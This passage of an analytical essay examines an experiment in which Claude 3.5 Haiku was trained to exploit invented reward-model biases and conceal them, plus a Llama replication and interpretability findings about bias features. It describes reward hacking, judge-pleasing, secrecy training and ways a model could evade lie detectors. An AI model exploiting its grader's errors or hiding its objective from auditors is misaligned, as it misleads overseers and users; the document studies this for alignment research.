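An explicit contrary instruction would help distinguish a model that still acts on the deleted instruction from a judge-pleaser. Suppose a user writes that the reward model no longer matters and that the answer should suit an ordinary reader. A model still acting on the deleted instruction should mostly comply, because the user's instruction is newer, whereas a judge-pleaser would comply only if it believed the judge would approve. This version of the habit account also cannot explain a spread that appears when researchers skip fine-tuning, because only that stage used the instruction.

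Other commenters argued about what the experiment implies for *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that there is no reason to expect the trained system to want reward. One commenter thought the experiment contradicted him, because the model had come to pursue reward without being told to. This overlooks the fact that the model wrote the fine-tuning examples under instructions to pursue reward. Another commenter replied that the essay concerned only simple methods that reinforce actions directly, whereas a language model has learned to imitate people who plan ahead, and may pursue reward if it knows enough about it. A third answered that he was a person and would not abandon his family to live in an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary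 device that gives people whatever experiences they like.

That last reply is central to the disagreement, because a model can know what earns reward and be able to plan for it without wanting it. On the character account, training would make the model want reward because the examples look like the work of somebody who wants it, but on the habit account, a network without that want could produce the same examples just as easily.

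### A drive that belongs to no character

A third possibility is that the network itself pursues high scores without the Assistant, or any other character, wanting them. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without characters. Networks that started with random settings and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. *The Persona Selection Model* lays out a range of views on how far something similar happens in language models.

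The purest form of the character account is what the paper calls the operating system view, which holds that the network only runs simulations and every aim belongs to somebody in the simulation. The shoggoth view is at the opposite extreme. It is named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that internet artists often draw wearing a smiling mask. On this view, the network has goals of its own, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah compare it to an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. Studying Hamlet's character alone wouldn't explain the speech. The comparison is imperfect because the actor is human, while the shoggoth might not have anything like a human mind.

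The router view, which lies between the other two, is that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to write as. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged. It might learn to estimate how bored the user is and, when boredom rises too far, switch to another Assistant with different interests. The chatbot as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

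A router could produce most of what the auditors saw. For a recipe, it might select a cook who puts chocolate in everything; for Python, a programmer who came from a language where camelCase is normal; and for Chinese, an effusively polite host. Each character would be sincere, but the router would select among them based on what scores well.

The model could even keep the secret without writing as a character who lies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to write as an Alice who lies. Or it might usually write as Alice but switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, and Bob truthfully says that he doesn't know. Similarly, the model in the experiment might answer a question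 about its camelCase as someone who has never heard of the Oxford study, and a detector that looks for signs of lying would then find none.

The paper names three limits on such a router. It is much less sophisticated than the characters it chooses from. It may stop working in situations unlike those in training, so whatever it pursues will probably be easy to guess from the training. And the text at any moment still reads like some character's, because the router can only switch between characters. The first two limits make the held-out biases hard to explain with a router. The researchers' reward never depended on color words in Spanish, so that reward alone would not train a router to choose a character who uses them. The router would have to use what the network had learned from reading about reward models, and then it would no longer be so simple.

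There is little evidence about the stronger shoggoth view. When Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. A text predictor would do the same, and the result gives no sign of a hidden agent with its own plans. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It gave 88% probability to the side that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. Across many such pairs, the base model stayed near 50% for each side. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. This could be because the network itself has those preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, or because the Assistant's traits have spread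 to the network's other characters, which would fit the operating system view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not think such observations favor either view much.

The auditing model provides a little evidence of the same kind. When Marks and colleagues had it write both sides of a conversation, the simulated user revealed information about the biases in 11 of 900 transcripts (1.2%), compared with 0.2% for the Assistant. The secrecy seems to apply mainly to the Assistant, as one would expect if it were a trait of that character, but this doesn't show that the pursuit of scores does too.

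The likelihood of a drive outside any character depends partly on how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give two reasons to expect training to reuse characters. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that a model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to fit the examples. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. A critic makes a similar argument in the discussion around *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The critic argues that simulating a clever character was the easiest way to get a clever model up to about the level of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, but that models trained to reason have since done better with smaller networks. This may apply to the strongest models, but the experiment put an already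 finished assistant through only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. That is little training for developing a new agent, though it may be enough for a router.

### Selection without a theory of characters

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model does not assume that characters matter. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation in the network that influences what the network does. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that triggers a grab whenever trash appears in the middle of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning makes that pattern more influential. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about some result. That result could be long-term power, or just a closing bracket for every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest measuring a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities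 of the model's actions change.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a causal diagram to predict which patterns training will favor. A pattern leads to actions, the actions lead to reward, and reward gives the pattern more influence. In its example, a coding model earns reward for passing tests and for scoring well with a reward model. A pattern of trying only to pass the correct tests earns less reward than one that also includes passing the faulty tests and flattering the reward model. So when the reward is flawed, training favors other motives over the ones developers intended.

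In the auditing experiment, reward depended on keeping the secret and exploiting trained biases. A model could earn full reward by aiming at high scores or through what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, here a bundle of 47 habits that includes making excuses. The diagram has no path from color words to reward, yet the held-out biases became more common during reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation in these terms is that some general pattern favored both chocolate and color words, and gained influence because chocolate was rewarded. This framework does not establish whether that pattern was an aim or an association.

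When several patterns earn the same reward, Mallen and Shlegeris look to implicit priors, their term for everything besides reward that makes one pattern more likely than another. Simplicity favors the single aim, because a network may need fewer parameters to store one motive than 47. Habits have the advantage of speed, because a model that adds chocolate automatically does not have to work out what the judge would like. They also give a reason to doubt that bundles of narrow habits will last. Each time a model meets a new kind of task for which it has no habit but can predict what would score well, a general aim produces the better answer and is reinforced. Similarly, language models learn grammar instead of memorizing sentences, because grammar helps with every sentence.

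This argument is weaker for the auditing experiment than for the training of a large commercial model. The fine-tuning data contained an average of at least 870 examples of each trained bias, so the model had plenty of practice with every trained bias, and it was never rewarded for dealing with an unfamiliar one. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly concede that if developers use only a few kinds of reward in real training, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

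The authors do not expect training to find the best-scoring motives, because a model often never tries the behavior that would have scored highest. They also say the order of events could matter. A model caught cheating early may never discover a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says the theory's most important omission is how a model's own reflection affects its motives. A judge-pleaser that thought about its aims might endorse them or decide it would rather be something else, and the diagram can't be used to predict which.

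### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ least on where the spread comes from. An Assistant that serves the judge has to know what the judge likes, a model that acts as if following a deleted instruction to maximize the score needs the same knowledge, and a model that associates the behaviors with one another must have learned those associations somewhere. Every account except the one in which the model becomes an eccentric therefore predicts that a model given the same rewards without having read the documents will show little spread to the held-out biases. Withholding the documents can show whether the model was only becoming more eccentric, but not whether it used its knowledge to pursue an aim.

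A common internal cause would rule out 47 unconnected habits. It would not by itself rule out associations, which are also linked by one shared topic. To support the character account, the cause should also be part of how the network represents the Assistant, and it should respond to what the model believes the judge likes, so that reversing the belief reverses the behavior. If the model learned a router instead, the network should represent a different sort of writer for each kind of request, and the common cause should be in how it chooses between them.

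The three explanations differ most in what they predict about conduct that the documents never mention. A judge-pleasing character should also flatter a human rater, write a test's expected answers into its code and hide a mistake that the judge would punish, provided it knows how the judging works. If the model learned associations, its behavior should stay close to what the documents describe. A model acting on the deleted instruction might try some of these things to satisfy a reward model, but it should have no general tendency to please judges and should stop when told to. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a relevant "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even though accepting reveals this motive.

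The three accounts make quite different predictions about ordinary training. If the experiment worked only because densely linked documents or a deleted instruction directed the model's attention to the judge, the risk to other assistants depends on whether their training includes anything similar. Developers do train on invented documents. *The Persona Selection Model* mentions that Anthropic has done so to give its models examples of AIs that behave admirably. On this account, such documents would create the risk only if they also described what the judge likes, and a deleted instruction would do so only if it told the model to pursue a score. A drive outside any character would depend more on the amount of reinforcement learning, and should become more likely as that amount grows. On the character account, the risk depends on how much a model knows about its judge's errors and how strongly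 the rewarded answers suggest a character who knowingly exploits them. Ordinary answers are only weak evidence of such a character. Suppose a slightly padded answer is 1.05 times as likely to come from a judge-pleaser as from a sincere helper. If the judge-pleaser starts with a probability of 0.001, it would take 142 independent examples to make the two equally likely. Training supplies far more than 142 examples, but a sincere helper who happens to be long-winded explains the padding just as well, and well-meaning, long-winded people are common in pretraining text.

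## Whether the spread to untrained biases came from what the model had read

To test whether the documents mattered, Marks and colleagues put the original Claude 3.5 Haiku through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without first training it on the half million documents. It exploited the five held-out biases in 17% of cases beforehand and 20% afterward, a difference within the margins of error. The model trained on the documents reached 45%.

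This is evidence against the eccentric, the character who simply likes to add irrelevant things. Training on odd answers can make a model odd in general. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes trying to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was vague. The model then asked all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" If Haiku had learned something similarly broad, such as to add something irrelevant to every answer, its held-out rate should have risen without the documents too.

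The choice of the five held-out biases doesn't explain the result either. In a second training run, the researchers kept climate change and color words in the held-out set but replaced the other three with a risky coding habit in Swift, one-sentence paragraphs in Korean, and story characters introduced in alphabetical order. In a third, they held out querying databases wastefully, asking for a tip in German, using exclamation marks in Portuguese, avoiding polite forms in Japanese, and the extra rhymes about writing the poem. With the documents, the average held-out rate rose in all three runs. Without them, it fell in the second and third.

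Together the three held-out sets contain 12 of the 52 biases, so the spread isn't limited to color words and compliments. A fair comparison of reading about a bias with being rewarded for it would need biases that were held out in one run and trained in another. Several biases fit that description, but the paper reports results for individual biases only for the original set. The three runs also share the same documents and the same method of filtering examples, so a flaw in either could affect them all.

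### Examples that slipped through the filter

The filtering missed some examples. The researchers read a sample of the fine-tuning data and found a few that exploited held-out biases, so Haiku might have learned to use color words by copying them. Copying alone isn't enough, because the model trained without the documents had the same chance to copy and its held-out rate barely moved. But that model also learned the trained biases rather poorly, even with tens of thousands of examples to copy. The documents may have made Haiku learn faster from examples, so that the few the filter missed were enough to teach it held-out biases.

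A few examples can have a large effect when the rest don't settle how the model should behave. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. The training documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules and ignore cost. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. Afterwards, when the charter required a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, that figure fell to 13%. The stray examples in Haiku's training were in a similar position, because hardly any others were relevant to the held-out biases.

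Marks and colleagues therefore ran a version without fine-tuning examples, going straight from the documents to reinforcement learning. They dropped the tag in front of the documents, because a model trained with it exploited biases too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior much. They also left out the secrecy training and stopped after 75 steps instead of 100, because the answers deteriorated faster. The rate at which the model exploited held-out biases still rose. When they skipped the documents as well, the model learned little.

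So the spread can happen without stray fine-tuning examples. It can also happen without the deleted instruction, since this model never trained on answers written under it. The instruction may still have contributed to the main model's behavior.

The researchers did not filter the answers during reinforcement learning in this run. A Spanish recipe with both chocolate and a color word could therefore earn a reward for the chocolate, and training would also make the color word more likely. How much this matters depends on whether the two tend to occur together in the model's answers.

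Some invented numbers show why. Take requests for recipes in Spanish, where both biases could apply. Suppose that in a fifth of its answers the model is inclined, for whatever reason, to do what reward models like, and then exploits each bias half the time. In the remaining answers it exploits each a tenth of the time. Overall, 18% of the recipes contain a color word:

P(color word) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

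Among the recipes with chocolate, the share is much higher, because more than half of them come from the inclined fifth:

P(color word, given chocolate) = (0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.1²) / 0.18 ≈ 0.32

Rewarding chocolate will therefore make color words more common, even though the reward doesn't depend on them. If chocolate and color words were unrelated, the words would appear in 18% of the chocolate recipes too, and rewarding chocolate wouldn't make them more common.

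So the missing filter is less damaging than it looks, because something in the model must still link the biases for the spread to occur. Marks and colleagues point out that most of the documents deal with a single bias, so Haiku probably didn't link chocolate to color words just from seeing them side by side. They think Haiku more likely associated both with a common factor, RM-sycophancy. That may be right, but the documents also share a subject, and associating both biases with the topic of reward models would produce the same correlation as an aim of pleasing them.

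### A rise that nobody can explain

The test with newly announced biases measured how much more readily a model adopts reward models' preferences than those of mathematicians and other groups. This score rose even in the model that had never read the documents, though by less on average than in the main model.

The researchers say they don't know why. They wonder whether extensive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had degraded the model's answers in general, but that wouldn't obviously explain why the model treated reward models differently from mathematicians.

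A mistake in the fine-tuning data may have contributed to the spread. The researchers meant to delete every scratchpad in which the model had planned how to please the reward model, but they accidentally left scratchpad tags in 44 of about 70,000 examples. One of the auditing teams used these tags as a clue. If the text inside the tags was also left in, even a model that had not read the documents could have learned to connect its odd new habits with reward models. Repeating the run without these examples would show whether they mattered.

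The result can support either of the main accounts. The response to new biases was the best evidence that Haiku had learned something more general than a list of habits. If a model whose held-out rate stayed flat shows some of the same response, perhaps the test partly measures something other than an aim. A defender of the character account can reply that a judge-pleaser that had read nothing about the judge would behave the same way. It would follow a preference announced in the prompt, but it would not add color words to Spanish answers, because it would not know that reward models score them higher. This reply has trouble explaining where such a character came from, because without the documents, putting chocolate in an omelet doesn't look like an attempt to please anyone.

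### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents, without the tag, but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, which is easier to run with publicly available tools.

For each chat request, the researchers drew six answers from the model that had read the documents. For four of them, they instructed the model to maximize the reward model's score and began its plan with a line about exploiting the biases from the Oxford study. The other two answers came from the plain request. A classifier counted the biases each answer exploited, and the researchers paired the two answers with the most biases with the two that had the fewest. They discarded any answer in which a held-out bias appeared or could have appeared. After training the model on these pairs, they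 used a second round of DPO to teach it secrecy.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the model on five trained biases and the five held-out ones, with 100 requests for each. They had Claude write requests for which exploiting the bias would be plainly out of place, such as asking for a hummus recipe to test the chocolate bias. DPO raised the exploitation rate on both sets, and the secrecy training did not undo this. The rates aren't comparable with Haiku's, which came from ordinary chat requests, but the spread reappeared in another developer's model after a different kind of training. They report no run without the documents, so the evidence that reading caused the spread still comes from Haiku.

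They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which Llama imitated the high-scoring answers. This raised the trained biases but lowered the held-out ones to below their level after training on the documents alone. In the original experiment, the same kind of training had raised Haiku's held-out rate from 20% to 34%.

The researchers tentatively blame their filter. They suspect that it was better at noticing a color word in a Spanish answer than at noticing that a Spanish answer could have had one. Some Spanish answers without color words would then have stayed in the training data. The two methods treat such leftovers differently:

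SFT raises log P(better answer)

DPO raises log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer)

Under SFT, each leftover example trains the model to write Spanish without color words. Under DPO, neither answer in the pair has color words, so the pair does little to train the model to omit them. The model instead learns from the difference between an answer that exploits several biases and one that exploits none.

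This explanation is plausible, but it holds only if the Llama filter erred mostly in one direction, and the errors that Marks and colleagues noticed in their own filter went in the opposite direction. The models' starting points may also matter. Haiku's tag had kept its rate of exploiting the held-out biases near that of an untrained model, so the rate could not fall much further. Llama read the documents without the tag and may already have been exploiting those biases more often.

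Baines and colleagues saw a similar decline in an unrelated setting. They taught models about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with rules such as ending every line in a double semicolon. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of four of the rules. To the researchers' surprise, models of every size used the other four rules less as this training went on. Training on examples of only some described behaviors can evidently teach a model to limit itself to those behaviors.

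Llama could also have learned to act as though the deleted instruction were still in its prompt. The higher-scoring answers will usually have come from prompts that asked for a high score, and the lower-scoring ones from plain prompts. DPO therefore trained Llama on something close to the difference between answering with that instruction and answering without it. A model that learned to behave as if the instruction were still there would exploit the held-out biases, as would a model that had learned to please the judge.

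Either of them should also have followed the newly announced biases, and Llama hardly did. Its score rose only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 11 points for Haiku. The two tests of generalization don't move together across the different runs:

| Run | Held-out biases | Newly announced biases |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, full training | Rose from 17% to 45% | Rose by 11 points |
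| Haiku, no documents | Rose from 17% to 20% | Rose, by less on average |
| Haiku, no fine-tuning | Rose | Rose |
| Llama, documents and DPO | Rose | Rose slightly, within overlapping intervals |

If a single aim produced both effects, a model that showed one clearly should usually show the other. The character account can reasonably explain each exception, but it requires a separate explanation for each model. Haiku without documents had no information about what reward models score highly in Spanish, and Llama may be worse at applying an article about one subject to a question about another.

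### What examples add to reading

Researchers had known since 2023 that a model can act on a description without seeing examples, but often doesn't. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. When they repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the model performed the right task in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, it succeeded in 17%. Even small models could recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. Google DeepMind's Gemini researchers also found that their early models could list the traits in the documents but did not reliably show them in conversation. Haiku likewise scored 90% on the quiz about the Oxford study but hardly changed its behavior.

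Berglund and colleagues also added three further chatbots to the training data, with both descriptions and demonstrations. GPT-3 then became better at imitating the chatbots for which it had seen only descriptions. They intended the added examples to teach the model that descriptions are a good guide to behavior.

The documents described the biases and also AI systems that exploit them. Fine-tuning trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases, and Haiku may have gone on to exploit the remaining five because the documents described AIs doing so. It would then be imitating those AIs, whether or not it aimed for high scores. This explanation belongs with the habit account, and it explains the difference between the runs with and without documents just as well as the character account does.

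An experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that such imitation can explain part of an effect like this one. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations of five of the seven clauses in a charter. Reading about the charter raised the rate at which the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and raised the rate for Google's Gemma 3 27B from 26% to 37%. When the researchers substituted general descriptions for the documents in which dispatchers applied those two clauses to particular cases, the gain shrank in both models. Marks and colleagues did not make the equivalent change to their documents, so it is unclear how much of the spread in Haiku depended on stories about AIs that exploit the biases.

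Besides supplying behaviors to copy, documents can affect how a model generalizes from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents that attributed these preferences to a fondness for affordable things, while the other had read documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. In both cases, documents and examples together had more effect than documents alone.

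This is encouraging for the character account, because it shows that what a model has read can determine which motive it takes from ambiguous examples. The 47 trained behaviors are ambiguous in much the same way. But a motive acquired like this may be fragile, as the dispatcher that abandoned its charter after 164 contrary examples shows. Berglund and colleagues found another way in which it can fade. They rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews and, much more heavily, for writing them in German:

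reward = positivity (between 0 and 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompts were in English and never mentioned German. A model that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the larger reward, while one that had was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 steps. By then, it also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. The description had led the model to answer in German, but reward had made this a habit that no longer depended on the description. The same could have happened with Haiku's trained biases, but it explains the held-out biases less naturally, because the reward formula ignored them.

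### Reversing the judge's preference

The main model's behavior could come from a character that uses its knowledge to please the judge, or from a network that has associated the behaviors with one another or is copying the AIs it has read about. Neither the run without documents nor the run without fine-tuning distinguishes between these explanations. The response to newly announced biases was supposed to help distinguish them, but it was weak in Llama and appeared in Haiku even without the documents. On the behavioral evidence, the character account is therefore a reasonable explanation of the main model, but not clearly better than the better versions of the habit account.

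A sharper test would change what the model believes about the judge and see whether its behavior follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed one at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They train two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. For one copy, the grader prefers a certain feature of computer code and users prefer its opposite. For the other copy, they swap the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the feature:

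gap = rate when the grader likes it and users don't − rate when users like it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences. A fixed habit would be equally strong in both copies, so the gap would be about zero. The researchers also checked that the documents described only what each party likes and never showed AI models acting on those preferences, because a model could have imitated such examples.

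They set the grader against another party because their first attempts, with one party at a time, had failed. In those attempts, they trained models to please a known authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and then taught them the preferences of another authority. The models changed their behavior by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model trained to please the leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Haiku could have the same problem if it were the misinformed helper, who assumes that users share a reward model's preferences. Marks and colleagues never trained a second copy with the preferences reversed.

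The method worked much better when the preferences were opposed. Højmark and colleagues tried it on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. When short programming tasks offered a choice between two ways of building a list, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method also identified the right authority in nearly every other comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

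The Llama replication's weights are public, so a similar test could be run on it to show whether the model tracks the judge's preferences or has only learned a set of behaviors. The test would be less useful for distinguishing a judge-pleasing character from a model that acts on a deleted instruction. A large gap is compatible with either, because Højmark and colleagues made their own grader-pleasing model by instructing it to serve the grader, deleting the instruction, and training the model on the answers.

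## What was found inside the model

The behavioral tests could not show whether the model used its knowledge of the judge to pursue a high score or had merely linked the 52 behaviors to one another. Marks and colleagues also examined some of what happened inside the network as it answered. Lindsey, Gurnee and others at Anthropic studied the same model more closely in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing how particular concepts inside it led to particular words.

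### How researchers find a feature and test it

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for one concept, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A concept usually corresponds to a direction, or particular combination of many of these numbers, which is called a feature.

To find features, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of features:

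x ≈ f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b

Each *v* is a feature's direction, each *f* measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training favors accurate sums that use few features, so on any one token nearly every *f* is zero. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They label a feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active, so a label such as "reward-model biases" is a human interpretation.

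Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the network's computation. It lets them trace how one feature makes another more active and, eventually, makes a word more likely. Because the imitation is imperfect, each trace is only a hypothesis about the real network. They test it by forcing a group of features to a different level in the original network and checking whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

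They illustrate this with a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin", and features for Texas are active as it does so. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model used the Texas features, which their activity alone would not show.

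Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes. Their results for the auditing model therefore show that certain mechanisms operate on certain prompts, but not how common those mechanisms are.

### A concept active in every dialogue

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for the auditing model. The transcoder's training text included the invented documents but no conversations and none of the answers used in fine-tuning. One feature was active almost only in text about the Oxford study or the biases it reported.

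The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in the usual dialogue format, with labels marking the human's turn and the Assistant's. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. When they removed only the labels, it was active in one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the held-out biases applies to requests for poems.

Five other features seemed to concern the biases, although their meaning was less clear. They were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the texts without labels. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they were chosen partly because the main feature fed strongly into them. Features chosen for that reason will tend to be active whenever the main one is, so these five are weaker evidence than they look.

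Marks and colleagues had found something similar with a sparse autoencoder of a million features. Across 100 ordinary requests, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time on the token that opens the Assistant's turn. Only two of the 83 concerned reward-model biases, but the invented documents made up just one in 10,000 of the texts used to train the autoencoder. They admit that they noticed a bias feature on this token before forming the hypothesis that the token holds information about the Assistant, so the count is an illustration of the hypothesis and not a test of it.

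They also found that one of their successes with features showed less than they had thought. The researcher who solved the auditing game in 90 minutes gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviors and found a bias feature active on it. But an ordinary text search for the same sentence, which doesn't use the audited model, ranks one of the invented documents 20th among millions of texts. The feature may have been responding only to talk of AI misbehavior. This objection doesn't apply to the token that opens the Assistant's turn or to a plain question about soup, because neither resembles the documents.

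### What happened when researchers suppressed the features

Lindsey and colleagues examined three requests on which the model exploited a bias, and suppressed the bias features in each:

| Request | Behavior | Status of the bias | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a verse about writing the poem | Held out | About 48% | About 12% |
| Top law schools | Says to call 911 about crimes | Held out | 42% | 6% |
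| Top law schools | Urges the user to vote | Trained, for politics | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient, in one word | Answers "chocolate" | Trained | Likeliest answer | "Vegetables" likelier |

In the poem case, the trace begins with features for the dialogue format and for AI. These activate the bias features, which combine with poetry features to activate features for adding a closing remark. Suppressing the bias features raised the probability that the model would end its answer after the poem, from 23% to 73%, without making its output nonsensical.

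The law-school percentages come from 50 sampled continuations per condition. After the suppression, none of the 50 urged the user to vote, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The model now had a 22% probability of stopping after the list of schools, so it usually still added something, though rarely about 911 or voting. Its tendency to add a closing remark apparently doesn't depend entirely on the bias features.

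The size of these effects is hard to interpret, because the researchers did more than switch the features off. In the poem and law cases, they forced them to minus ten times their usual level. A rough calculation shows why this matters. In log-odds, the fall from 48% to 12% is:

ln(0.48/0.52) − ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ 1.91

Moving the features from their usual level to minus ten times that level is a change of 11 units, while switching them off is a change of one. If each unit had the same effect, about 0.17 in log-odds, switching the features off would lower the probability of the extra verse only from 48% to about 44%. But networks do not respond that evenly, and because the transcoder captures only part of the concept, a strong intervention may compensate for the part it misses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the features influence the behavior, though it is a poor guide to how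 much of the behavior would disappear without them.

In the chocolate example, by contrast, the bias features only weakly promoted the answer "chocolate". Stronger routes bypassed them, running directly to the word from features that are active in any text about cooking, such as those for herbs and aromatics. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had hardwired chocolate into recipes while also strengthening a more general route through the bias features. The general route still mattered, since suppressing the bias features was enough to change the most likely answer to "vegetables".

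### A habit and a shared cause in the same network

The soup answer combines Anna's way of writing exams with something closer to Ben's. Thousands of rewarded examples gave the model a habit of adding chocolate, and it also had a mechanism that drew on what it had read about reward models. It had not been rewarded for adding the verse about the poem or the reminder to call 911, so those had to depend on something more general.

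This rules out the simplest version of the habit account, in which the model learned 47 unconnected behaviors, because the same group of features affected poems, law schools and soup. It also counts against the simplest version of the character account, in which the model adds chocolate only because it expects the judge to reward it. If developers removed the model's interest in the judge, or corrected its beliefs about what the judge likes, some of the trained behaviors would probably remain. A model that keeps adding chocolate after such a correction might still have started doing so to please the judge.

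The results are consistent with the better versions of the habit account, because a topic that was active whenever the Assistant answers, and linked to all 52 behaviors, would produce the same results. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar guess about the origin of the link, which is that fine-tuning tied the concept of reward-model biases to the Assistant because this was the simplest mechanism available. A model that still acted on the deleted instruction would probably also have the concept active in every dialogue.

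The law-school answers slightly favor a learned association over a judge-pleasing character. According to the documents, reward models score encouragement to vote highly in discussions of politics, and reminders to call 911 highly in discussions of law. A judge-pleasing character that remembered this should have mentioned 911 when asked about law schools, but the model more often urged the user to vote. An association could easily spread from politics to law, especially since training had rewarded the voting behavior. However, a judge-pleasing character that remembered the documents only vaguely might make the same mistake, and the evidence comes from a single prompt.

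It is also unclear whether the concept is tied to the Assistant or to the dialogue format, because removing the labels removed both. Testing a conversation between two other people, labelled with their names, would help separate them. If the feature were active there too, it would be tied to dialogues in general. Activity only when the Assistant spoke would support both the character account and an association with the Assistant in particular.

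### The replication's feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a shared feature in their Llama version. They used a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama, so it could not have learned a feature for the fictional study. They ranked features by their total activity on the token that opens the Assistant's turn and examined the top 20.

One of them, number 30277, was active when the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in parentheses, writing a needless decimal, recommending movies or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active where the invented documents mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these behaviors and connected that mechanism to what it had read.

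In the original Llama, though, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. The feature might respond to populations and decimals because they look like technical writing, but that can't explain the movie recommendations or the encouragement to vote. It is more plausible that training gave an old feature a new use. But the behaviors that Sheshadri and colleagues list are all trained biases, so a feature that marked whatever training had rewarded would fit them equally well. They report when the feature is active, but not what suppressing it does. Their evidence is weaker than that from the Haiku experiments, both for a common cause and for a link to the held-out biases.

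### From an active concept to a want

Lindsey and colleagues write that the model is "thinking" about the biases whenever it acts as the Assistant. Even if so, this would not show that the Assistant wants to satisfy reward models, just as a restaurant inspector who thinks about rats in every kitchen doesn't want to find them. The model may think about the biases because its secrecy training rewarded it for not mentioning them, and avoiding a subject requires keeping track of it.

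The suppression experiments show that avoidance cannot be the whole explanation. If the concept were active only to help the model keep its secret, suppressing it should not have removed the extra verse. But a concept can cause behavior without being a desire, as when the Texas features cause the model to answer "Austin".

All the behaviors in the table add something that reward models supposedly like, so a crude association and an aim would produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish the two by suppressing the bias features while the model answers a health question, where the documents give it a reason to leave doctors out. If the features serve an aim, advice to see a doctor should become more common. If they merely make the model think of whatever the documents mention, that advice should become less common. To rule out an association with leaving doctors out, researchers would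 also have to reverse the model's beliefs about the judge and check whether the same features then promote the opposite behavior.

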